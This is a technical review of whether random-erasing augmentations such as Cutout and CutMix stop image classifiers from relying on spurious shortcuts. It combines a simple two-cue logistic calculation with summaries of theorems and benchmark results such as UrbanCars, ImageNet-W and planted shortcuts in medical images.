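- w_c = log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for the shape

In views where a box hides the background, s = 0 and the model's score for a cow-like shape is 1.73. This is the logarithm of 5.67, the true odds given the shape alone. If the box hides the shape instead, the score for grass is 2.94, which is also the logarithm of the true odds. With both hidden, the score is 0 and the probability is 50%. Because the same two weights give the true probability in every case, no other pair can do better, however often the box hides either cue.

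For a cow standing on sand, the score is 1.73 − 2.94 = −1.21. The model gives "cow" a probability of 23% and classifies the image as "camel", as it would without erasing. The result is the same whether the box hides the background in 1% of views or 90%.

The experiment by Dagaev and colleagues fits this result. Their planted cue was missing from 70% of the training pictures, roughly as if a perfect eraser had removed it that often, and the networks still relied on it when it was present. The comparison is inexact because the same pictures lacked the cue every time, whereas random erasing would remove it from a different set on each pass.

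Wager, Fithian and colleagues (2014) proved a similar theorem for text in *Altitude Training*, which studies dropout that deletes random words from documents before they reach a classifier. They assumed that words occur independently once the topic is fixed, and that a document's length does not depend on its topic. Under those conditions, a given set of words gives each label the same probability whether the words are left over after deletion or make up a complete document, so deletion leaves the best possible decision rule unchanged. They add that a linear classifier may still learn different weights, because the best linear approximation for short documents can differ from the best one for long documents.

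Erasing changes how much the model gains from learning each cue. The table shows how much using a visible cue reduces average log loss, with and without the other cue available.

| Cue | Reduction in loss when the other cue is visible | Reduction in loss when the other cue is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Background (95% reliable) | 0.280 | 0.495 |
| Shape (85% reliable) | 0.056 | 0.270 |

The shape adds little when the background is visible, but almost five times as much when the box hides the background. Erasing therefore pushes the network to learn the shape as well, but not to stop using the background.

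Which cue benefits more depends on how often the square hides each one. Suppose the shortcut sits in the centre, where a 100-pixel square hides it in 21% of views, and the intrinsic cue always stays visible. The average value of learning the intrinsic cue rises from 0.056 to 0.79 × 0.056 + 0.21 × 0.270 = 0.101. Now suppose the shortcut is a corner tag, which the square almost never hides, and the intrinsic cue is in the centre. The value of learning the tag rises from 0.280 to 0.325, while that of the intrinsic cue falls from 0.056 to 0.044, so erasing increases the incentive to learn the shortcut. The actual effect is probably smaller because a real cow has more than one recognisable part, but erasing is still unlikely to help much against corner tags.

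### When the result changes

The calculation assumes unlimited data, training that runs until the weights are optimal, a shortcut that predicts better than the intrinsic cue, and cues that are independent given the label. Real training can violate any of these assumptions.

In a small training set, a shortcut may make no mistakes by chance. A cue that is right 95% of the time makes none in 36% of training sets of 20 pictures. Ordinary training can then bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by raising the background's weight, and the data don't require any particular weight for the shape. Erasing supplies views in which only the shape is visible, and these push its weight towards 1.73. But the background's weight still grows without limit, so the model still follows the background when the cues conflict.

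Wager and colleagues also found that deletion helps most when data are scarce. On film reviews, classifiers trained with more deletion improved faster at first but levelled off, and their advantage shrank as the training set grew. The proof that deletion reduces error assumes that the evidence is spread over many words. Wager and colleagues do not expect deletion to do well when a few features carry most of the signal, as with a single dominant shortcut.

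The frequency of erasing does matter if training stops early. When both weights start at zero, the first steps of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, raise them in proportion to 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90 for the background and 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70 for the shape. Erasing multiplies each rate by the share of views in which the cue is visible. If the box hides the background in more than 22% of views and never hides the shape, the model at first learns the shape faster. If it hides both equally often, the model still learns the background faster at first.

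When a network fits the training pictures with a shortcut, it has little left to learn, which resembles stopping early. Wager and colleagues explain that examples a logistic model already classifies easily hardly influence its weights, and that deletion makes some of them difficult again. The shortcut may have a larger head start in deeper networks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified network learns a strong and frequent shortcut faster early in training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a shortcut can later suppress the intrinsic feature.

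Erasing has a better chance of weakening a shortcut when the intrinsic cue is the stronger predictor. If the shape were right 95% of the time and the background 85%, the weights would swap, and at the optimum the network would follow the shape whenever the two cues conflicted. Erasing would then only have to help the network reach that optimum. The network may well need this help, because Hermann and colleagues found that networks with even one nonlinear hidden layer could favour a cue that was easier to extract over one that was more reliable. Linear models were nearly free of this bias, so the two-cue model probably underestimates how strongly networks favour a large or simple shortcut.

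Several weaker intrinsic cues can also outweigh the shortcut when combined. Suppose that the legs are also right 85% of the time, independently of the other cues given the label. Shape and legs together have a weight of 3.47, against 2.94 for the background. A model that has learned only the shape alongside the background misclassifies every cow on sand. One that has also learned the legs classifies such a cow correctly when both shape and legs are right, which happens 72% of the time (0.85²). If ordinary training stops at the shape and erasing brings in the legs, accuracy on these pictures would rise from zero to 72%. This is probably the best case for random erasing, although the background keeps its full weight of 2.94.

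Erasing can strengthen a shortcut when its cues are correlated. Suppose a model sees only two patches of grass, which always match, and the box hides each patch independently in 20% of views. When both patches are visible, the ideal weight is 1.47 each, or 2.94 in total. When only one is visible, its ideal weight is 2.94. No single pair of weights fits both cases, and the best compromise is about 1.8 each. On a whole picture, the grass then has a total weight of about 3.6, compared with 2.94 without erasing. Parts of the animal that usually appear together gain weight in the same way, so the net effect on pictures where the grass and the animal conflict is hard to predict.

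*Assumption-lean logistic regression with missing covariates* (Ray Choudhury, Verchand and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem is general. In a logistic model without the independence assumption, replacing missing cues with zero usually shifts the best weights, even with unlimited data. This happens because the probability of a label given only the visible cues need not follow a logistic formula. In the paper's simulations, replacing missing cues with zero still produced substantial error in large samples.

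The shift can favour a single strong cue over a group of weaker ones. Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, constructed a case with four cues. One cue is right 90% of the time. On every example, exactly two of the other three are right, so a majority vote among them is never wrong. Training with a mild penalty on large weights finds a rule that makes no mistakes. Training with each cue deleted half the time finds a rule that relies too much on the strong cue and is wrong on at least 10% of examples. When one of the three weaker cues is deleted, the remaining two may disagree, while the strong cue works alone. If the strong cue is a hospital tag and the other three are faint signs of disease, deleting cues at random makes the network rely more on the tag. Image erasing deletes neighbouring cues together, so the theorem does not apply directly, but the same thing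 could happen whenever a diagnosis depends on several signs at once.

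## What has been proved about the features learned under erasing

The calculations so far used models that gave each cue its own weight from the start. A real network starts without detectors for grass or muzzles and has to learn them during training. Several theorems describe which detectors a network learns and which it never learns. They assume simplified images and small networks, and only some cover erasing.

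### Features compete with memorised noise

*Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, by Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, models an image as a set of patches, each a long vector of numbers. One patch contains one of K good features, each of which identifies the class. For example, most cows might face right and a few might face left. Another patch contains strong random noise, different in every image. The remaining patches contain faint traces of features that point to the wrong class.

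A network can fit a training image in two ways. It can learn the feature, which also works on new images, or it can memorise the noise in that one image, which doesn't. Early in training, the gradient's push towards feature k is proportional to ρ_k, the share of images that contain it. The noise in a single image gets a push from that image alone, but a large one if the noise is strong. With n training images, the network learns the feature before it memorises the noise only if, roughly,

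n × ρ_k > σ^q

where σ is the length of the noise vector and q, at least 3, describes how steeply the network's activation function rises. Take σ = 10 and q = 3 and ignore constants. A feature then has to appear in more than 1,000 images. In a training set of 10,000, one that appears in 9,500 passes and one that appears in 500 fails. The network memorises those 500 images instead. It then classifies the whole training set correctly, and the gradient has little left to correct.

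Augmentation can change these counts. The kind Shen and colleagues analysed turns each feature into every other, as mirroring turns a left-facing cow into a right-facing one. With two features, the 10,000 images become 20,000, half with each feature, and both features pass easily.

They proved that without augmentation, when the network first fits all its training images by a clear margin, it has learned none of the rare features. Its test error is then at least about half the share of images that depend on them. With augmentation, it has learned all K features by that point, and the error is close to zero. The proof covers only that point in training, so the network without augmentation might still learn the rare features later. The proof also doesn't cover erasing, which cannot turn one feature into another and can only change how often each patch appears in training.

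The paper sketches an argument about shortcuts but does not prove it. It treats a shortcut as a noise vector that recurs in many images, more often in one class than in the other. Training pushes the network towards the shortcut in proportion to the difference between its frequencies in the two classes, which agrees with the early learning speeds in the two-cue calculation. Even a shortcut fainter than the noise can win if it recurs often enough.

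### Moving a planted shortcut

Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar tested the idea on CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and dogs. They generated one row of 32 random numbers and added it to a colour channel, in the upper half of some cat pictures and the lower half of some dog pictures. The numbers were the same in both classes, so the row indicated the class only by its vertical position. They varied the share of pictures with the row, trained a 20-layer ResNet five times for each setting, and tested it on pictures without the row.

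In one version of the training, the row moved up or down by at most two pixels on each pass through the data, while the rest of the picture stayed the same. This alone could improve test accuracy. With the row at height 9 for cats and 22 for dogs, the two classes' shifted rows never overlapped, so height still identified the class every time. But the shortcut became harder to learn, presumably because each exact height appeared only a fifth as often. Random cropping, which moves the animals' features as well as the row, sometimes raised accuracy further. When the rows started at heights 15 and 16, the two classes' shifted positions overlapped, and the planted row then made almost no difference to accuracy.

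The test pictures had no row, so higher accuracy means that the network had learned more about cats and dogs. It doesn't show that the network had stopped using the row, and the network might still have answered "dog" for a cat with the row in the lower half. Erasing also doesn't change a shortcut's position. A 16-pixel Cutout square hides at most half of a 32-pixel row, and the other half stays at its usual height.

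### Cutout with eight patches

Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, adapted this model to erasing. Their images also consist of P patches, and the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The patches are of three kinds:

- One patch holds a feature of the correct class. Features are common, rare or extremely rare, as a cat's face might be common in photographs and its tail rare.
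- One patch holds strong noise, plus a faint trace of a common feature from a randomly chosen class.
- The other P − 2 patches hold weaker background noise.

The network has two trainable filters, w₊ and w₋, one for each class. It applies both to every patch x_p and computes

f(X) = Σ φ(w₊ · x_p) − Σ φ(w₋ · x_p)

where φ is a smoothed leaky ReLU, a function that passes positive values through and shrinks negative ones. A positive total means class +1. Ordinary training minimises the average over the training images of log(1 + e^(−y f(X))). Cutout training sets C of the P patches to zero and averages the same loss over every possible choice of those C patches, where C is less than half of P. The removed patches need not be neighbours, so the model ignores the shape of the box.

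Early in training, how fast the network learns a feature depends on the number of images that contain it, and how fast it learns noise depends on the squared length of the noise vector. The theorems assume this order, from fastest to slowest: common features, strong noise, rare features, background noise, extremely rare features. In one example from Oh and Yun, each image has eight patches, two of which are removed, and there are n = d^0.4 training images, where d is the number of values in a patch. The image counts and squared noise lengths, in the same order, grow as d^0.40, d^0.39, d^0.30, d^0.25 and d^0.205. These exponents are close together, so the theorems need a very large d.

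Under ordinary training, the network first learns the common features. It then fits the other images by memorising their strong noise, and after that the gradients are too small for it to learn anything more. This holds even if training continues long after the network has fitted every image, a case Shen and colleagues had left open.

The three theorems give the test accuracy for each kind of training, where ρ_R and ρ_E are the total shares of images with rare and extremely rare features. The last column gives an example in which 80% of images have common features, 15% have rare ones and 5% have extremely rare ones.

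| Training | Features learned | Test accuracy, apart from a vanishing term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Common | 1 − ½(ρ_R + ρ_E) | 90% |
| Cutout | Common and rare | 1 − ½ρ_E | 97.5% |
| CutMix | All | 1 | 100% |

The factor of ½ appears because the network's accuracy is at chance on images whose feature it has not learned. Oh and Yun also trained such networks with these three shares, using 300 images of three patches each and removing one patch for Cutout. Their settings did not satisfy all the assumptions of the theorems, but the networks trained with each method learned the features listed for that method in the table.

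Cutout helps because it sometimes removes the strong noise and leaves the feature. With eight patches and two removed, there are 28 possible pairs:

- In 6 of them (21%), the strong noise goes and the feature stays.
- In 6 (21%), the feature goes and the strong noise stays.
- In 1 (4%), both go.
- In 15 (54%), both stay.

In the 21% of views that have the feature without the strong noise, the only other thing to learn from is background noise. The network learns the rare feature because it learns rare features faster than background noise. Cutout doesn't help with extremely rare features, because they are slower to learn than background noise and at least four of the six background patches always remain. Removing three patches instead of two would raise the useful share of views from 21% to 27%, but would also remove the feature more often. Oh and Yun point to the same trade-off in choosing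 the size of Cutout's square.

CutMix instead fills the gap with part of another image and mixes the labels. Oh and Yun proved that when the CutMix loss is at a minimum, every patch of every training image in a class contributes equally to the network's output, whether the patch holds a common feature, a rare one or noise. Near that minimum, the network has therefore learned all the features, but it has also memorised the noise, which they warn could hurt performance on real images.

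### A shortcut in place of the noise

All of this noise is independent of the label, so memorising it is overfitting, not learning a shortcut. To be a shortcut in this model, grass in pictures of cows would have to depend on the label, and it would then count as a common feature, which all three kinds of training learn. The test images come from the same distribution as the training images, so grass would predict the label in them too, and a network that recognised cows by grass would also be right on the test images.

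The model cannot represent a cow on sand either, because each image has only one feature at full strength. The theorems therefore support the claim that erasing makes a network learn more features, but not that it makes the network drop a shortcut. The CutMix result could even be a reason for concern, because if equal contributions also held for patches of background, six patches of grass would outweigh two patches of cow.

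Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, studied a setting closer to the shortcut problem. Each class has two features, such as the nose and tail of an aircraft, and either is enough to identify the class. Most images show both features strongly, and a few show only one. The augmentation sometimes weakens one randomly chosen feature and leaves the other intact. Li and colleagues treat Cutout, random cropping and colour changes as examples of this augmentation.

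Ordinary training provably learns only one of the two features for each class, and the random starting weights determine which. On test images that show only one feature, accuracy is then about 50%. With erasing, the network learns both features and classifies nearly all of these images correctly. Erasing leaves some training images with only one feature, so a network that has learned only the other can no longer fit the training data.

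Li and colleagues had two useful features in mind, but the two can also be read as a cow's shape and the grass around it. Their theorem then predicts that erasing helps with a cow in front of a blank wall, where the grass is missing. It makes no prediction for a cow on sand at full strength, because it allows features of other classes in an image only at a strength of 0.4 or less, compared with at least 1 for the image's own features. The theorem also assumes that the augmentation is equally likely to weaken either feature, which is far from true for a tag in the corner that the erasing box almost never reaches.

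Their experiments measured only accuracy on data similar to the training data. On CIFAR-100, Cutout raised the accuracy of VGG-16, an older image network, from 63.69% to 66.86%, while random cropping raised it to 69.27% and CutMix to 71.53%.

### Why a learned shortcut blocks other features

*Gradient starvation* usually refers to one learned feature preventing a network from learning another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines it more broadly. Under this definition, one feature starves another if increasing the first feature's strength in the data, s₁, reduces the trained network's response to the second, z₂, so that dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0. The paper proves that this happens when the two features differ in strength and occur partly in the same examples. The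 proof covers two classes and two features, in a network wide enough to behave like a linear model.

This happens because the gradient of the log loss for an example is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the network gives the correct label. Suppose a network has learned to detect grass and gives the correct label a probability of 95% for a picture of a cow. The gradient is then 0.05. If a box hides the grass, the probability falls back to 50% and the gradient is 0.5, ten times as large. If the box hides the grass in 21% of views, the average gradient for learning the muzzle is 0.79 × 0.05 + 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.14, almost three times what it would be without erasing. As the network grows more confident about grass, nearly all of this gradient comes from the erased views.

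Other common methods of regularisation may not have this effect. In an example from *Gradient Starvation*, a small network had to separate two curved groups of points in a plane. After the points were shifted slightly, a nearly straight boundary could separate the groups by a narrow margin, and the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout and a different optimiser did not change this. Erasing might still change it, because erasing would sometimes remove the horizontal position from an example. Dropout would have left that position available in every example if it acted on units inside the network, as it usually does.

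The paper's remedy is to penalize large network outputs, which keeps the network from becoming very confident and so leaves some gradient for weaker features. Erasing restores the gradient by hiding the shortcut, so it works only for shortcuts that the box covers. If the dominant feature also holds in the test data, however, starvation can reduce overfitting because the network ignores the weaker features.

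### Whether networks abandon shortcuts

A larger gradient for an intrinsic feature, such as an animal's muzzle, does not necessarily reduce the weight a network puts on a shortcut, such as the grass in the background. Theory from 2024 and later suggests that networks tend to keep a shortcut even after they have learned the intrinsic feature. Most of this work concerns ordinary training rather than training with erasing.

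*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) used artificial datasets in which the complexity of the shortcut and of the intrinsic feature could be set separately. Simpler or more reliable shortcuts slowed the learning of the intrinsic feature. Given unlimited data, the network eventually learned the intrinsic feature perfectly, even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time, but it also retained the shortcut. One group of neurons detected the shortcut, another detected the intrinsic feature, and the last layer combined them.

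Qiu and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Reliance on the shortcut fell, mainly because the retraining reduced the weights from the shortcut neurons. This suggests that erasing helps a network build a detector for the muzzle, while retraining on balanced data reduces the weight given to the grass. They did not test the two methods together.

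In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, the label depends on whether two inputs are equal (the intrinsic feature), while a third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. The paper proves that if λ is small enough, the network learns the shortcut exponentially fast and then relies on it almost completely, so accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong. This happens even with enough data to learn the intrinsic feature if the shortcut were absent. The intrinsic feature's growth rate shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident in the shortcut, which is an extreme case of gradient starvation.

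With more exceptions, the simulated networks did learn the intrinsic feature, again in separate neurons and without fully forgetting the shortcut. For an idealised single neuron, the paper derives the time until the intrinsic feature overtakes the shortcut. If the intrinsic feature starts at size 0.01, the formula gives a time about five times as long with 1% exceptions as with 10%, and about 32 times as long with 0.1%.

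Exceptions, such as a picture of a cow on sand, matter so much because they both reward the network for learning the muzzle and penalise it for relying on the background. Erasing can produce any number of views with the grass hidden, but these only reward the network for learning the muzzle.

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, measured the effect of exceptions using real pictures. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own border colour, trained a small network and tested it on pictures without borders. Accuracy was 78.2% when the border matched the class in half of the training pictures. It fell to 74.8% when the border matched in 80% of them, 58.5% at 95%, and 10.2% when it always matched, which is about what guessing among ten classes would give.

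Truong and Truong argue that such results come from weight decay, which gradually moves a network from a shortcut solution with large weights to a better solution with smaller ones. The theory is less convincing than the measurements. It requires the shortcut solution to have the larger weights, but the paper justifies one of its assumptions by saying that the shortcut solution has the smaller ones. The predicted relation between weight decay and when the change happens also failed on CIFAR-10. Truong and Truong did not use erasing to weaken the border, and an erasing box that has to stay inside the picture could never hide all four sides at once.

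*Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026) proves that training with random Gaussian masks on the inputs steadily reduces the loss until it reaches a floor set by the strength of the masking. On average, the masking smooths the loss and adds a penalty that depends on the data. This convergence guarantee does not determine which of two cues the trained network will use.

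### Cues that work alone and cues that need company

Helmbold and Long's example showed that deleting cues at random can favour a cue that works alone over several that must be combined. Texture and shape may differ in this way. A patch of fur can identify an animal by itself, but the parts of an outline must be visible together, so hiding one part may spoil the outline and leave the fur as informative as before.

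*Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2020) proved a version of this for dropout on the inputs. An interaction of order k is an effect of k inputs together that no smaller group of them can explain. If training deletes each input independently with probability p, the average effect of such an interaction shrinks by a factor of (1 − p)^k. This is exact when the effect is a product that becomes zero if any of its inputs is zero. At p = 0.5, a single input keeps 50% of its effect, a pair keeps 25% and a group of four keeps about 6%. The gradients shrink in the same way, so the network also learns interactions more slowly. More data or longer training doesn't remove this bias.

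Their experiments agree with the theorem. They added k random inputs to newsgroup texts, along with a new class that was the correct label only when all k inputs exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell as k rose, from 0.375 with one added input to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. On New York bicycle-hire data, where demand depends on combinations of hour, day and week, the best rate was zero.

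Lengerich and colleagues assumed that inputs disappear independently, but an erased box hides neighbouring pixels together, so its effect depends on how far apart the parts are. Suppose three parts of an animal are each hidden in 20% of views. With independent deletion, as in dropout, all three are visible in 0.8³ = 51% of views. If they lie so close together that a box always hides them as a group, all three are visible in 80%. If they are so far apart that a box can hide only one at a time, all three are visible in 40%. By this calculation, erasing a box leaves a small local pattern fully visible more often than dropout does, and an overall shape less often. A texture that covers the whole animal remains visible somewhere in almost every view.

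This suggests that erasing should make networks rely less on shape and more on texture. *Cut-Thumbnail* (2021) makes a similar argument against CutMix, whose pasted pieces show texture but no complete shape. It proposes pasting a reduced copy of a whole image instead, which preserves the shape.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, directly tested whether Cutout makes a network rely more on shape than on texture. They used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with the skin of an elephant. A network's shape bias is the share of its answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. A 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet had a shape bias of 19.5%, compared with 21.4% when Cutout was applied to half the training pictures.

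Cutout thus did not increase the network's preference for texture. If anything, the preference weakened slightly, as texture answers fell from 48.4% to 45.2% of all pictures while shape answers rose only from 11.7% to 12.3%. Adding random noise to whole pictures had a much larger effect, raising the shape bias to 30.7%.

Random cropping did have the predicted effect. The same type of network had a shape bias of 28.4% when trained on centre crops and 19.5% when trained on random crops. Three other networks also had a lower shape bias with random crops. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith explain that random crops often cut off parts of a large object, which makes its shape a less reliable cue than its texture. Their crops could be as small as 8% of the picture, so they could remove far more of the outline than a typical erased box does. The network trained with Cutout was also trained on random crops,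 which may already have caused most of the loss in shape bias. The result is therefore reassuring for someone who adds Cutout to a standard training recipe, but larger boxes, or erasing without random crops, could still favour texture.

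## How to test against a known shortcut

In theory, erasing can help a network learn to recognise a cow's muzzle without making it rely any less on the grass. To check this in a real network, researchers need a known shortcut that they can add, remove or reverse in the test pictures.

### A controlled comparison

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a shortcut. Either plant one, such as a coloured square on most pictures of one class, or find one that already exists in the data and work out how to add it to test pictures or take it away.
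2. Note how often it matches the label in training, how large it is and where it sits, since its size and position determine how often a box can hide it.
3. Train several networks with erasing and several without, and keep everything else the same. Train another set on the same pictures without the shortcut, as a baseline.
4. Choose the erasing settings and the stopping point on validation pictures in which the shortcut does not predict the label.
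5. Test every network on pictures with the shortcut absent, balanced (equally common in every class) and reversed (pointing to the wrong class).

The tests in step 5 are not interchangeable. The fully trained two-cue model classifies by the background whenever the background and the animal's shape conflict. The table compares its accuracy with that of a model that uses only the shape.

| Test pictures | Model that follows the background | Model that uses only the shape |
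|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 95% | 85% |
| Background absent | 85% | 85% |
| Background balanced | 50% | 85% |
| Background always wrong | 0% | 85% |

The two models get the same score when the background is absent, because that test only measures whether a network has learned the shape. The balanced and reversed tests are needed to measure whether it would ignore the grass.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways of correcting shortcut reliance when the validation pictures had the same shortcut as the training pictures. They concluded that choosing models and settings this way was unreliable because counter-examples were scarce. For example, if two independent shortcuts each match the label 95% of the time, both will fail to match it in only one or two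 of 500 validation pictures. Tuning the size of the erased box on such a set therefore optimizes it for in-distribution accuracy.

### Cars with two shortcuts

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, ran this kind of comparison with two shortcuts at once. Each picture in their dataset, UrbanCars, is a composite with a car in the centre, a street or country scene behind it, and a smaller object on the right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The network has to classify the car as an urban type, such as a saloon, or a country type, such as a pickup.

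In the 8,000 training pictures, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both fail to match in only 0.25% of the pictures, or about 20. In the test pictures, each matches half the time. Li and colleagues calculated the accuracy a 50-layer ResNet would have on pictures with the same mix of matches as the training set, then how many percentage points it lost when the background, the object, or both didn't match.

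| Training | Accuracy on the training mix | Loss, wrong background | Loss, wrong object | Loss, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Cutout | 97.8% | 15.8 | 10.4 | 71.4 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |

When the background and the object were both misleading, the ordinary network classified 28.4% of the cars correctly and the Cutout network 26.4%. Guessing would have given 50%, so both networks were relying mostly on these two shortcuts.

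When both shortcuts are wrong, accuracy drops by much more than the sum of the two single-shortcut drops. The two-cue calculation suggests that this happens because the cues' effects multiply. A cue that is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds of the answer it favours by 19. If the background and the object disagree, they cancel out, and the shape of the car determines the answer. If both are wrong, they multiply the odds of the wrong answer by 19 × 19 = 361, and the shape of the car has to outweigh that. A researcher who reversed only one shortcut would have measured an accuracy above 80% and might have concluded that the network mostly recognised cars.

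The differences between Cutout and ordinary training are too small to mean much. The test set has 500 pictures, so about 125 combine a wrong background with a matching object. Half a percentage point of those 125 is less than one picture. Li and colleagues averaged six runs but did not report how much the runs varied.

The test of erasing was also mild, because Li and colleagues applied Cutout with a probability of only 0.1. Erasing could therefore have hidden the object in at most a tenth of the views. The result doesn't show whether heavier erasing would weaken the object shortcut. Heavier erasing would probably do little about the background shortcut, because no box can hide all of the background without hiding the car too.

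The results also depend on when training stops. After one pass through the training data, the ordinary network's answers agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and with the object in 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. Li and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on its worst combination of car, background and object. They could identify that version only because they had labels for both shortcuts. Someone without those labels might choose a version that relies more on the shortcuts.

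CutMix almost tripled the accuracy lost to a wrong background. Li and colleagues attribute this to its area-based labels, which teach the network to weight its answer by area, and the background fills more of the picture than the car. They found the same pattern on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted mostly onto matching backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 73.9% with ordinary training, 74.9% with Cutout and 47.4% with CutMix.

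### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had added deliberately. Many of the training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. None of the validation pictures of cartons has one, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classified only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% across all classes.

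To test for this shortcut, Li and colleagues created ImageNet-W by laying a half-transparent line of Chinese characters across every validation picture. Because each picture exists with and without the watermark, any change in the network's answer must come from the watermark. The table shows results for networks trained from start to finish with each method. Mixup blends two whole pictures, and AugMix combines several distorted copies of the same picture.

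| Training | Accuracy without watermark | Points lost with watermark | Points gained on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 26.7 | 40 |
| Cutout | 77.0% | 18.0 | 32 |
| Mixup | 76.1% | 18.6 | 38 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 16.8 | 36 |
| CutMix | 78.5% | 14.8 | 22 |

With Cutout, the loss was a third smaller. (Elsewhere, Li and colleagues give Cutout's loss as 16.3 points.) This reduction is the best result for erasing in their study, and the shortcut was a local one in the middle of the picture, where a box is most likely to cover it. On diffuse shortcuts, the Cutout network did slightly worse than the ordinary one. For example, when objects were given the background of a random class, it lost 5.9 points and the ordinary network lost 5.5.

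Hiding the watermark may not account for the whole improvement. Mixup and AugMix reduced the loss by about as much without blanking out anything. Also, the accuracies of the Cutout and CutMix networks, 77.06% and 78.58%, are almost exactly those that Yun and colleagues reported when they introduced CutMix, so Li and colleagues may have compared these networks with an ordinary one whose training recipe differed in other ways too.

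The loss also combines two effects, because the characters both make the network more likely to predict "carton" and obscure part of the picture. When Li and colleagues used an Arabic watermark instead, the ordinary network lost 7.8 points but gained only 4 on cartons, so most of that loss probably had nothing to do with the shortcut. A network trained on partly hidden pictures might lose less simply because it is better at classifying them. The gain on cartons is a more specific measure. It was 40 points in the ordinary network and 32 in the Cutout network, a difference of four of the 50 validation pictures of cartons. The average probability of "carton" over all pictures is better evidence that the watermark had less influence on the Cutout network. Adding the watermark raised it by 7.6 percentage points in the ordinary network and by 2.9 in the Cutout network.

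Li and colleagues then repeated the comparison with less compute. They froze every layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 except the last, and retrained that layer with each augmentation. Cutout now made almost no difference, with a loss of 25.1 points against 25.4 without it. This version provides little evidence about the features that erasing produces, because the frozen layers kept the detectors they had learned in ordinary training. Retraining could only change how much weight each detector received. In the two-cue model, hiding cues at random leaves the best weights unchanged, so a small effect is expected.

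Augmentation that targeted the watermark worked well even with the frozen layers. Li and colleagues laid random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters over training pictures of all classes, varying the text, size and position. The loss fell to 5.78 points, and accuracy on pictures without the watermark hardly changed. The frozen detectors evidently held enough information to classify most pictures correctly despite the watermark. Unlike Cutout, which only hides the watermark on some cartons, this augmentation put watermarks on other classes, such as hens and goldfish, so a watermark no longer indicated a carton.

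### Planted shortcuts in medical images

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, compared shortcuts of different kinds. They trained 18-layer ResNets to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays and to tell malignant from benign skin lesions. In each set of images they planted one of three shortcuts, which went with the disease:

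- faint random noise over the whole image, like the traces of a particular scanner
- a small square in a fixed place, like a hospital tag
- a small square in a different place each time, like a treatment device

Their measure of reliance is the share of diseased patients that the network detects in images with the shortcut, minus the share it detects in images without it. A value of 0 means the shortcut makes no difference, and 1 means the network detects every diseased patient with the shortcut and none without it. The percentages in the table give the shortcut's prevalence, meaning how strongly it was associated with the disease in training.

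| Images and shortcut | Trained without shortcut | Ordinary, 100% | Cutout, 100% | Ordinary, 85% | Cutout, 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, noise | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| X-rays, fixed square | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| X-rays, moving square | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Skin, noise | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Skin, fixed square | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
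| Skin, moving square | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Cutout did not help against noise, as expected for a diffuse shortcut. It helped against the moving square in both image sets, but against the fixed square only on skin lesions. These gains were clear when the shortcut always accompanied the disease. When it did so 85% of the time, the differences between Cutout and ordinary training were mostly smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Even the best Cutout result at 100%, a difference of 0.28, is far above the 0.05 of the network trained without the shortcut.

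The first column of figures shows why the comparison needs that baseline. On skin lesions, a network trained without the noise still had a difference of 0.41, presumably because noise damages the image, so zero would be the wrong target. With the noise at 85%, ordinary training did better than the baseline, perhaps because the network had adapted to noisy images.

Boland and colleagues used the recommended settings for each method without tuning them. They cite the Random Erasing paper for the method they call CutOut, so their boxes may have varied in size and shape. Small rotations and flips, which move the square, worked better than CutOut against a fixed square on skin lesions (0.16 against 0.45 for CutOut), but hardly helped on X-rays.

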